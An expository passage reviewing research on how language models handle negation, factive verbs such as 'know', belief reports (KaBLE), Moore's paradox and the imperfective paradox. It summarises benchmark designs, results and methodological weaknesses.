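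In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) asked whether larger models handle negation better. They ran six existing tests on models from GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). In one test, models completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of…", and the researchers measured how much weight the models' top predictions gave to wrong words such as "painkiller". Larger models made this mistake more often. But small models may have scored better because they had never learned what ibuprofen is, and so were unlikely to predict "painkiller".

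On NLI pairs with negation, GPT-Neo generally did worse than chance at every size. Truong and colleagues note that earlier models of this kind were close to chance even on ordinary NLI, so this result isn't clear evidence about negation either.

Training to follow instructions made a bigger difference than size. On one set of negated NLI pairs with three labels, GPT-3 scored 26.7% and the instruction-trained InstructGPT scored 64.0%. Telling InstructGPT that the question involved negation raised its score to 67.3%. But on MoNLI, which tests words such as "dog" and "mammal" in negative sentences, InstructGPT scored 47%, where guessing would give 50%, and the same hint lowered its score to 40%. In a small trial, Truong and colleagues found that ChatGPT did well on difficult items from these tests, and they warn that their main findings may not apply to newer models.

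### Producing an alternative

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a simpler task. They negated questions from six existing benchmarks, turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?". Two of the benchmarks cover facts, two require reasoning about invented worlds and two have questions about images. Each question had up to four negated versions, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna checked 126,756 pairs for grammar, ambiguity and scope, and 105,048 passed. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which can change a question's meaning by adding a reference to time.

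Yoon and colleagues scored the answers in three steps, using only the cases that passed each step for the next. They first checked whether the model answered the original question correctly, then whether its answer changed under negation, and finally whether the new answer was of the right type, such as a city. GPT-5.6 Luna did the scoring and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 97%, 98% and 85% of cases for the three steps. These are the averages across benchmarks:

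| Model | Original question right | Same answer repeated under negation | Right type, if the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
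| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

(Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their averages cover four benchmarks.)

On average, the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital, it can avoid "Madrid" when asked about Spain but may wrongly answer "Paris" when asked about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their favourite.

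### Is repeating the answer a failure to understand "not"?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless right answers, so a model that says "Madrid" can't be struggling to find one. But the question is also very odd, and someone who received it in a message might assume "not" was a typo and reply "Madrid" to be helpful. The checks on the questions covered grammar and meaning but deliberately ignored naturalness. People also checked the questions and the scoring, but Yoon and colleagues did not measure how people would answer. A model that took "not" for a typo would probably repeat its answer to the question without "not" more often when it was sure of that answer, so the link with confidence fits this explanation too.

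RippleEdits, one of the six benchmarks, makes the typing-error explanation less likely because it uses unfinished statements instead of questions. "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not…" is a fairly ordinary way to begin a sentence, yet GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer in 56% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 49%. A natural request, such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain", would be a useful control. A model that answers this correctly but says "Madrid" to the odd question has probably misjudged what the user wants rather than overlooked "not".

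Counting only the questions a model originally answered correctly makes sense, because a model that wrongly answers "Barcelona" to the original question can repeat it when the question is negated and be right. But this leaves only a third to just over half of the questions, and a different selection for each model, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 comes partly from different questions. The rates might also be lower on questions the models know less well.

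In another way, the scoring is generous, because a changed answer passes if it has the right type, even if it is false. If a man was both a footballer and a coach, a model would pass by answering "footballer" when asked what his occupation is and "coach" when asked what it is not. The rates also combine four forms of negation, and Hasan and colleagues found that even changing "incorrect" to "not correct" can greatly affect accuracy.

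Yoon and colleagues do not state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) lists both as capable of reasoning and notes that the default setting varies by provider. Reasoning could matter a great deal, since it greatly improved GPT-5.4's handling of stacked negations in Gu and Chen's test. The rates at which the two models repeated themselves, 52% and 40%, therefore come from one unspecified setting and may be much lower with reasoning switched on.

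### How a model replaces one answer with another

To find out how models produce an alternative, Yoon and colleagues examined four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where negation did change the answer. They looked at the point just before the answer begins, so their account applies to direct answers. Compared with the original question, they found three changes:

- Some attention heads, small units that each gather information from particular words, draw less on "Spain". This weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
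- Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons favour particular cities, such as Paris.

The researchers then tested whether these changes cause the new answer. They subtracted the average change that negation makes to the model's internal state, roughly the reverse of how Nguyen and colleagues added "not" to translations. At the most effective layer, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3 12B. In a more targeted test, they reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to their values for the question without negation, which restored the original answer in 56.3% of cases. The reset moved the balance between the two answers 35% of the way back to its value without negation, compared with 2% when they reset randomly chosen parts.

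The first test worked less well in other models. At the layer chosen for comparison, subtracting the difference raised the share of original answers from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1 8B.

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the same changes were weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. The researchers strengthened the changes in 606 failed cases by removing what five heads drew from these words and doubling the effect of negation on the 256 neurons. The model still repeated its answer in 57.6% of these cases, and between 54% and 67% of the failures remained in the other three models. Nearly all of the improvement in Gemma 3 12B came from changing the neurons, since changing the heads alone left 94.9% of the failures.

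Yoon and colleagues conclude that suppression can be too weak to overcome the support for the original answer. They have good evidence that suppression is weaker in failures, but the selected heads did not support the original answer more in failures than in successes in any of the four models. The link between confidence and repetition therefore still has no demonstrated cause.

Zhou and colleagues give a different account. They found that models mainly built a representation of the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas", which a separate shortcut then overrode. They saw signs of this construction in more than 80% of examples and signs of suppression in more than 30%. The two accounts are compatible, because a weak correction could also be overridden by a shortcut. Neither study's intervention repaired most of the failures, so other causes may also be involved.

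### Can training reduce the repetition?

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called ALiT. It exaggerates the effect that negation already has on the model's scores for the first word of the answer:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

If β is 1, the target is the model's present behaviour under negation. The method increases β until another word leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led the runner-up before negation. For example, if "Madrid" scores 10 and the runner-up, "Paris", scores 6 on the original question, and negation changes these scores to 8 and 7, then "Paris" must win by 4, the original lead of "Madrid". This requires a β of about 2.7, which gives "Madrid" 4.7 and "Paris" 8.7. A more confident original answer has a larger lead, so it requires a larger reversal.

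The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from PopQA, one of the two benchmarks about facts, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a specific alternative, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and DPO teaches the model to prefer an alternative over the original. For each answer type, diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

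| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five benchmarks | Right type, other five | Diversity, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

DPO would have looked best if answers had been scored only on whether they changed, but nearly half of its new answers on the other benchmarks were of the wrong type. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to repeat the same few alternatives. ALiT avoided both problems, and the average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

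One published breakdown is hard to reconcile with ALiT's gains. In it, the trained model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases where the original answer was also its top-ranked answer under negation, and in 67.1% of cases where it was not. An overall rate should lie between these two figures, but the main results are 85.0% and 96.6%. Different ways of averaging might explain the gap, though the paper does not discuss it. Yoon and colleagues also did not test the trained model on inference sets such as CondaQA, so it is unclear whether ALiT improves reasoning about negation or only teaches the model to change its answer.

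## What have controlled sets shown about factivity and presupposition?

To find out whether a model treats "know" as factive, a researcher can put a clause after the verb, negate the sentence or turn it into a question, and ask each time whether the clause is true:

| Sentence | With "know": is the bridge closed? | With "think": is the bridge closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana knows/thinks that the bridge is closed. | Yes | Can't tell |
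| Dana doesn't know/think that the bridge is closed. | Yes | Can't tell |
| Does Dana know/think that the bridge is closed? | Yes | Can't tell |

The first row alone would not identify a presupposition. "Dana proved that the bridge is closed" also establishes that the bridge is closed, but "Dana didn't prove that the bridge is closed" does not. The second and third rows separate "know" from "prove", and the "think" column reveals a model that accepts every clause. But negation changes none of the answers in the table, so a model that ignores "not" would still get them all right. The set also needs sentences in which "not" changes the answer, such as "Workers didn't close the bridge".

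### Early results with BERT

In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) took 1,498 sentences from MNLI, covering 137 verbs. They paired each sentence, and a negated version of it, with the clause after the verb. Three people rated each of the 2,996 pairs from −2 (the clause is definitely false) to 2 (definitely true).

People often drew conclusions that the verb does not guarantee. They rated an agency's unwillingness to compromise at 1.7 when the sentence said that it "has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", and at −1.0 when it "has not indicated" this. Context also mattered, as it did in the CommitmentBank. Given "I do not know that I was born to succeed", people rated the claim that the speaker was born to succeed at only 0.3, although "know" is factive.

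BERT, which was trained on MNLI and gave labels without written reasoning, showed the same tendency more strongly. Ross and Pavlick converted people's ratings to the three NLI labels and found that BERT matched them on 62% of affirmative sentences with factive verbs but only 29% of negated ones, which test for a presupposition.

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, added the missing control for negation. Their dataset, IMPPRES, covers eight kinds of expression that trigger presuppositions, such as "only" and possessives. For each kind, a program generated 100 groups of 19 sentence pairs. "Jo's cat went" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so does "Did Jo's cat go?". The researchers credited a model with recognising this in the question only if it passed two other items in the same group:

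- It had to accept that "Jo's cat went" entails "Jo has a cat".
- It had to recognise that "Did Jo's cat go?" leaves open whether Jo's cat went.

Without the second condition, a model that overlooked the question form would get credit by accident. On the groups that passed, BERT recognised the presupposition at least 80% of the time. A much simpler model that ignores word order reached 90%, but it did no better than chance on the controls, so it was scored on fewer groups. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that word order hardly matters here because a word such as "only" usually triggers its presupposition wherever it appears. No model reliably recognised that "Did Jo's cat go?" does not imply anything about whether Amy has a cat, so the high scores may partly reflect a tendency to accept any similar hypothesis.

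Newer models may still fail to treat what follows "know" as fact. In *From Factuality to Meta-Factivity*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 ten times about the sentence "Everyone knows that the development of the West requires capital and technology". The model called the clause after "knows" uncertain nine times and factual once. When the sentence added that knowledge and talent were needed even more, the model answered "factual" all ten times. The main text does not specify whether step-by-step reasoning was on. The probe has only four sentences, all with the same clause, and a model might hesitate to call such a general claim a fact whatever verb comes before it. Asking about the claim on its own would have been a useful control.

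### KaBLE

The best-known recent test is KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues presented it in *Belief in the Machine*, a 2024 preprint covering 15 models, and published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

KaBLE starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are facts checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are versions with details changed to make them false. In one false sentence, Pope Urban III calls the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Thirteen tasks, each applied to all 1,000 sentences, give 13,000 questions. These five show the main contrasts, with p standing for one of the sentences:

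| Task | Right answer if p is true | Right answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None set |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |

Other tasks nest one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows that p".

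The main result came from the fourth task. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o confirmed the speaker's belief 98.2% of the time when it was true and 64.4% when it was false, while DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. R1 always reasons before answering. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning mode, but the prompt told models to review the information before choosing an option, so it could also write out some reasoning.

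A press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares older models with those released since GPT-4o in May 2024:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
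| Drop from true to false beliefs, "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison in KaBLE. Newer models confirmed false beliefs 95% of the time when a third person, such as James or Mary, held the belief, but only 62.6% of the time when the speaker held it. A model with no grasp of false belief would also fail on the third-person version, so the difficulty must come from something about the first-person version.

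In the Stanford University interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, the study's senior author, attributes the failure to models lacking a "complete or consistent mental model" of the user. A simpler possibility is that models misunderstand the question. "Does James believe that p?" is an ordinary comprehension question, but people rarely ask others "Do I believe that p?", especially just after stating that belief. A model might take the question as a clumsy request to check p. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, had already described the failure as confusing recognising a belief with verifying a fact.

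Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when "really" was added to the question, making it "Do I really believe that p?" Dolan reports this as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But "Do I really believe that p?" is a different question, about whether the speaker is sincere or sure, and a statement of belief doesn't settle that.

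### What KaBLE shows about "know"

According to Dolan, the study also found that most models lack a robust understanding of "know" as a factive verb. When a speaker claimed to know something false, models rarely pointed out the contradiction and instead tried to verify the statement or rejected it.

KaBLE's scores cannot support this conclusion. If a speaker says "I know that the First Crusade aimed to end Buddhist rule" and asks whether that is true, taking "know" at face value leads to "yes", but the historical facts lead to "no". The answer key in the preprint by Suzgun and colleagues sensibly sets no definite answer for such items, so they cannot be used to tell whether a model has gone wrong. When the claim is true, the answer is "yes" whatever the verb, so a model that has learned the fact can answer correctly while ignoring "know".

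The claim about factivity therefore depends on how models explained their answers. The reply "No, the Holy Land was under Muslim rule" is useful even though it doesn't mention that nobody can know a falsehood. This omission is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the verb.

Some evidence suggests that "know" affects models' answers. Pablo Haya Coll, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that models were good at verifying statements introduced by "I know" but did worse with beliefs. A cleaner test would use claims that no model could check, such as the one about Dana's bridge. If a model then answers that the bridge is closed when the sentence uses "knows", but that it can't tell when the sentence uses "thinks", the verb must have made the difference.

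### Does the result depend on "believe"?

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated KaBLE's fourth task with 18 expressions, including "think", "am certain", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families. The models could write a chain of thought, but each reply was limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

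The researchers subtracted each model's accuracy on false claims from its accuracy on true ones. With "believe", the average gap was 28 percentage points. It was 50 with "vaguely remember", 49 with "am certain" and −14.7 with "seriously doubt", where models did better on false claims. When the speaker stated a confidence between 0% and 80%, the five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims barely changed.

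Some of these differences may come from the items. "Remember" is on Ross and Pavlick's list of factive verbs, so strictly speaking, nobody can remember the false claim that the Holy Land was under Buddhist rule. "No" is therefore a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that…?", but the gold label is "yes". The published template, "Do I [verb] that X?", is also ungrammatical with "am certain" or "was told", and the paper does not describe any adjustment. Neither problem affects "think", "suppose" or "seriously doubt".

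The average for "believe" also hides large differences between models:

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B hardly have the problem. Model size does not explain the pattern, since Gemma 3 4B does far better on false claims than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

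### Are the models answering a different question?

Nguyen and Salim call their diagnosis task confusion. In their view, models can report what a user believes but check the claim instead. The results for "seriously doubt" help to show what this checking involves. The right answer in this task is always "yes", so a model's accuracy is simply how often it says "yes". Three imaginary responders would answer as follows, and the last row gives the real average for the ten models:

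| Responder | "I believe", p true | "I believe", p false | "I seriously doubt", p true | "I seriously doubt", p false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what the user said | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says whether p is true | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Says whether the user is right | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ten models, share of "yes" | 89% | 62% | 54% | 69% |

Models did worse on true claims with "seriously doubt". If they had ignored the verb and judged only p, they would have done better on these claims too. This suggests that they often took the verb into account and judged whether the user's attitude was correct. A model doing this would answer "yes" when a user doubts a falsehood, because the user is right.

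The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sorted 9,000 replies by their main strategy, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 200 (kappa 0.78). In 42.9% of the replies, the tested model checked whether the claim was true. For instance, Gemma 3 12B responded to the sentence about the First Crusade by correcting the pope's name and the religion, and concluded that the answer was "no". When the claim was false, replies that checked it were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other replies.

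As Nguyen and Salim acknowledge, this is only a correlation, because some feature of a prompt might encourage both fact-checking and a wrong answer. A correct answer can also rest on a misreading. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to one false claim because, according to its explanation, the question asked whether the statement was true and the statement was "already given as true".

For stronger evidence, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. These are the average scores:

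| Expression | True claims, no instruction | False claims, no instruction | False, required | False, permitted | False, forbidden | True, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four belief verbs | 86.2% | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% | 94.5% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 83.2% | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% | 89.1% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 79.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 54.4% | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% | 78.1% |

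(The four belief verbs are "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".)

All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so a reminder of the topic cannot by itself explain why the belief verbs score 37.2% with one instruction and 80.7% with another. The reminder may have helped a little, since even permission to check facts raised the score from 48.3% to 56.8%. Task confusion explains much of the failure, but perhaps not all, because a gap of about 14 points between true and false claims remains for these verbs when the prompt forbids fact-checking.

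Because the correct answer is always "yes", an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise every score in the "forbidden" columns. Nguyen and Salim still found the improvement after moving "Yes" to different positions among the options, but this rules out only a preference for a position. Questions with the answer "no" would show whether the models had merely become more agreeable. For example, after "I doubt that p", the researchers could ask "Do I believe that p?".

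In all ten models, the prompt's final token attended more to a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Weakening this attention while Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answer raised its accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy in judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the change did not simply make it say "yes" more often. In the other nine models, weakening attention had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Several of them had little room to improve, but two small Qwen models and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B had plenty of room.

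Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier model or DeepSeek R1, which had the largest drop. GPT-4o's drop to 64.4% looks like the failures they studied, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause. Because they set a limit of 512 tokens, their results provide little evidence about models that reason at length. They also used only single-turn prompts, so the instruction might work less well in a long conversation.

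### One verb and one question are too few

KaBLE showed that many models often answer "no" to "Do I believe that p?" when p is false. The published paper's title has a much broader claim, that language models "cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact". The first-person result came from one verb, and even adding "really" to the question changed it considerably. Changing the verb reversed the gap in one case, and a one-sentence instruction removed most of it in several models.

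Verbs also affect people's judgments, so a difference in a model's score between two verbs doesn't necessarily indicate a defect. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied 41 open-weight models and found that the non-factive verb "thinks" made both models and humans more likely to attribute a false belief. A dataset that uses only one verb cannot separate the verb's effect from the ability it is meant to test.

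A broader version of KaBLE's belief task could cross four features:

| Feature | Versions | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | True, false, impossible to check | Whether the model's own knowledge affects its answer |
| Attitude | "Believe", "think", "doubt" | Whether the result depends on one verb |
| Right answer | "Yes", "no" | Whether the model tends to agree |
| Question | "Do I believe that p?", "What did I say I believe?" | Whether the model has misread an odd question |

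The last row matters because the failure may not be limited to yes/no questions. In the Stanford University interview, Zou describes telling ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?". ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. This question is harder to mistake for a request to check the claim. The exchange is a single anecdote, but a controlled set could repeat the test with hundreds of claims.

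Task confusion is a less serious problem than an inability to represent beliefs, but it can still cause harm. A model tutoring maths has to identify a student's misconception before correcting it, and students will not usually tell it not to fact-check. In other situations, the user needs the model to check facts, as when a health question is based on a false claim (see "What does a failure or a pass show about the model?").

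### Moore's paradox

KaBLE requires a model to keep a belief separate from the truth. Another kind of sentence tests whether a model can connect what someone says with what they believe. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since people are often unaware of rain. But it sounds absurd, because anyone who sincerely says it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this problem in 1942.

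Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, built a controlled set from 200 simple statements, each with three endings:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Coherent | The side gate is closed, but that's okay. |
| Moorean | The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that. |
| Contradictory | The side gate is closed, but it isn't. |

The researchers told each model that a person called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. They tested 12 models with reasoning on and off: four from the Qwen3.5 family, four from K2-Horizon, three from Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Only Haiku with reasoning on departed from this order. Reasoning made every family accept the Moorean sentences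 less often, though the size of the drop varied widely.

Models might simply have memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd. Zheng and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they reworded the second half or inserted other material before it, no family became more willing to accept the sentence, although a few individual models did. They then kept the words the same and changed the situation. In the new version, a teacher asks students to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is perfectly sensible. The table shows how much the classroom setting changed the share of "yes" answers:

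| Sentence | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that. | +40 points | +53 points |
| The side gate is closed, but that's okay. | +15 points | +6 points |
| It's my turn, but I don't believe that. | +10 points | −4 points |

The last sentence is a control. It has the Moorean form and the classroom setting, but "It's my turn" is not on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it. The small change for this sentence shows that the setting did not make models accept odd sentences in general. Most models responded to whether Robin was reading or asserting.

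Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgments by reasoning about what Robin believes. They had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of 12 situations. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. Given the Moorean sentence, a consistent model should rate a situation as likely only if it would expect Robin to say the sentence there. With reasoning off, the model families broke this rule in 2% to 34% of the situations they should have excluded. With reasoning on, the figure rose to between 27% and 58%.

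Many of these mismatches involved cases like one in which Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to trust it. Most models treated "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" as an unlikely thing for Robin to say, but when given such a sentence, they treated this situation as a likely explanation. This may be reasonable, since a listener who hears something strange may settle for the least strange explanation, even if the speaker would more naturally have said something else. The study has no human results for this part, so it is unclear whether people would be more consistent.

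The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on a learned rule. In 70% of the reasoning traces produced without context, the models rejected the Moorean sentence by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences instead of working out what an assertion requires of a speaker. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, that they tested only one form of the paradox in English, and that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

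Rewording an item can show that a model has not memorised the sentence, but it can't rule out that the model is applying a rule from a philosophy textbook, because the rule covers every rewording. Applying the rule is a fault only where it doesn't hold. Haiku may have made this mistake with the skywalk, where about half of its reasoning traces used the rule to reject Robin's sentence. But the gold label there depends on a disputed theory. If people may assert whatever their evidence supports, the sentence is acceptable, but if they may assert only what they believe, Haiku was right to reject it.

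## What have controlled sets shown about tense and aspect?

Most tests of aspect concern the imperfective paradox, the fact that "was running" implies "ran" while "was building a gazebo" does not imply "built a gazebo". The paradox suits a controlled set because the two premises have the same grammar but lead to different conclusions.

Activities such as running have what linguists call the sub-interval property, meaning that any part of the activity is also an instance of it. *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2024) gives the example of listening to music for 30 minutes. Each of those minutes was also spent listening to music, so someone interrupted by a phone call has still listened to music. Building a gazebo lacks this property, because someone who stops halfway has not built a gazebo.

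"The carpenter was building a gazebo" can be true even if no gazebo ever exists. In the 1970s, the linguist David Dowty explained this with "inertia worlds", imagined continuations of a situation in which nothing interrupts the normal course of events. In his account, the sentence is true if all these continuations end with a finished gazebo, even if a storm or a lack of money stops the work in reality.

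The whole phrase determines whether the event it describes has a built-in endpoint. In *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025) contrast swimming in a lake, which has no such endpoint (atelic), with swimming across the lake, which does (telic).

### Early tests

*Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman, 2019) introduced TEA, a set of 11,138 sentence pairs that differ in tense and aspect. For example, "George has acquired the house" entails that George owns it, but "George is acquiring the house" does not. Two of the researchers labelled every pair and at first disagreed on just under 20%. They were unsure, for instance, whether someone who "will buy" something "will choose" it, since the person may have already chosen it.

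The models tested on TEA ranged from word2vec, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, to BERT, and none were trained on the dataset. No model beat a simple rule that gives the most common label for each combination of verb forms. The rule got 80% right, while two networks trained on other NLI data got 58% and 51%. Most of the models could only measure how similar two phrases were, which is a poor guide to whether one follows from the other. In word2vec, "is visiting" was about as similar to "has left" (0.58) as to "will leave" (0.57), although a person who is visiting London will leave it and has not yet left.

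*Aspectuality Across Genre* (Kober, Stone and colleagues, 2020) trained classifiers to distinguish telic from atelic verbs, which TEA did not cover. On phone conversations in which one person guides another around a campus, the best classifier got 69% right, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common label. On an older set of written sentences, a classifier that saw only the verb got 87% right. But only 70 of the roughly 570 verbs in that set occurred with both labels, so a classifier could do well by memorising each verb's usual label. A model that classifies verbs correctly may still draw the wrong conclusion from "was building".

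### ImperfectiveNLI

Ma and Miyao tested the conclusion itself. ImperfectiveNLI has 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, and each appears once with an interruption and once without:

| Condition | Premise | Claim | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| Open-ended telic event | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
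| Interrupted activity | The same athletes, "but it started to hail" | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| Interrupted telic event | The same carpenter, with a storm wrecking the unfinished frame | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |

The labels come from semantic theory. Three native speakers rated the grammar, fluency and clarity of the sentences, but nobody answered the items to provide a human baseline.

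The main test covered seven open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to act as a strict logician, avoid common-sense assumptions and give a one-word answer, so there was no step-by-step reasoning. The first three columns below show accuracy, and the last three show how the answers to the interrupted telic items divided up:

| Model | Activity | Open-ended telic | Interrupted activity | Interrupted telic: "false" (correct) | Interrupted telic: "true" | Interrupted telic: other |
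|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 2% | 85% | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% | 92% | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 47% | 98% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 100% | 2% | 94% | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 100% | 0% | 88% | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 6% | 96% | 3% | 50% | 47% |
| GLM-4 9B | 100% | 3% | 98% | 14% | 75% | 11% |

Six of the seven models scored at least 98% on activities and at most 6% on open-ended telic events. They treated nearly every "was doing" as implying "did". Their high scores on activities therefore don't show that they understand aspect, since a program that always answers "true" would score 100% on those items. Only Qwen2.5 often correctly answered that the outcome was unknown.

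Ma and Miyao call this error teleological bias, a tendency to assume that people who pursue a goal reach it. They also mention a simpler explanation, that models apply the rule "if someone was doing it, they did it" to every verb. If models rely on expectations about goals, they should conclude that someone ate a strawberry more often than that someone wrote a novel, which people often abandon, whereas the simple rule should make both conclusions equally common. Six models answered "true" for at least 94% of the open-ended telic items, which fits the simple rule at least as well as teleological bias.

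Another weakness is that the telic and atelic items use different verbs, so a model might treat "build" and "run" differently for reasons unrelated to endpoints. A pair such as "Mia was swimming in the lake" and "Mia was swimming across the lake" would keep the verb the same. Some verbs are also hard to classify. "Dry" is on the telic list, but as Pruś and colleagues point out, laundry that is drier than it was this morning has dried a bit, even if it is still damp.

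### After the storm

On the interrupted telic items, the models answered "true" 54% of the time. That answer is wrong on any reading, because a sentence saying that a storm destroyed the frame doesn't guarantee that the gazebo was finished.

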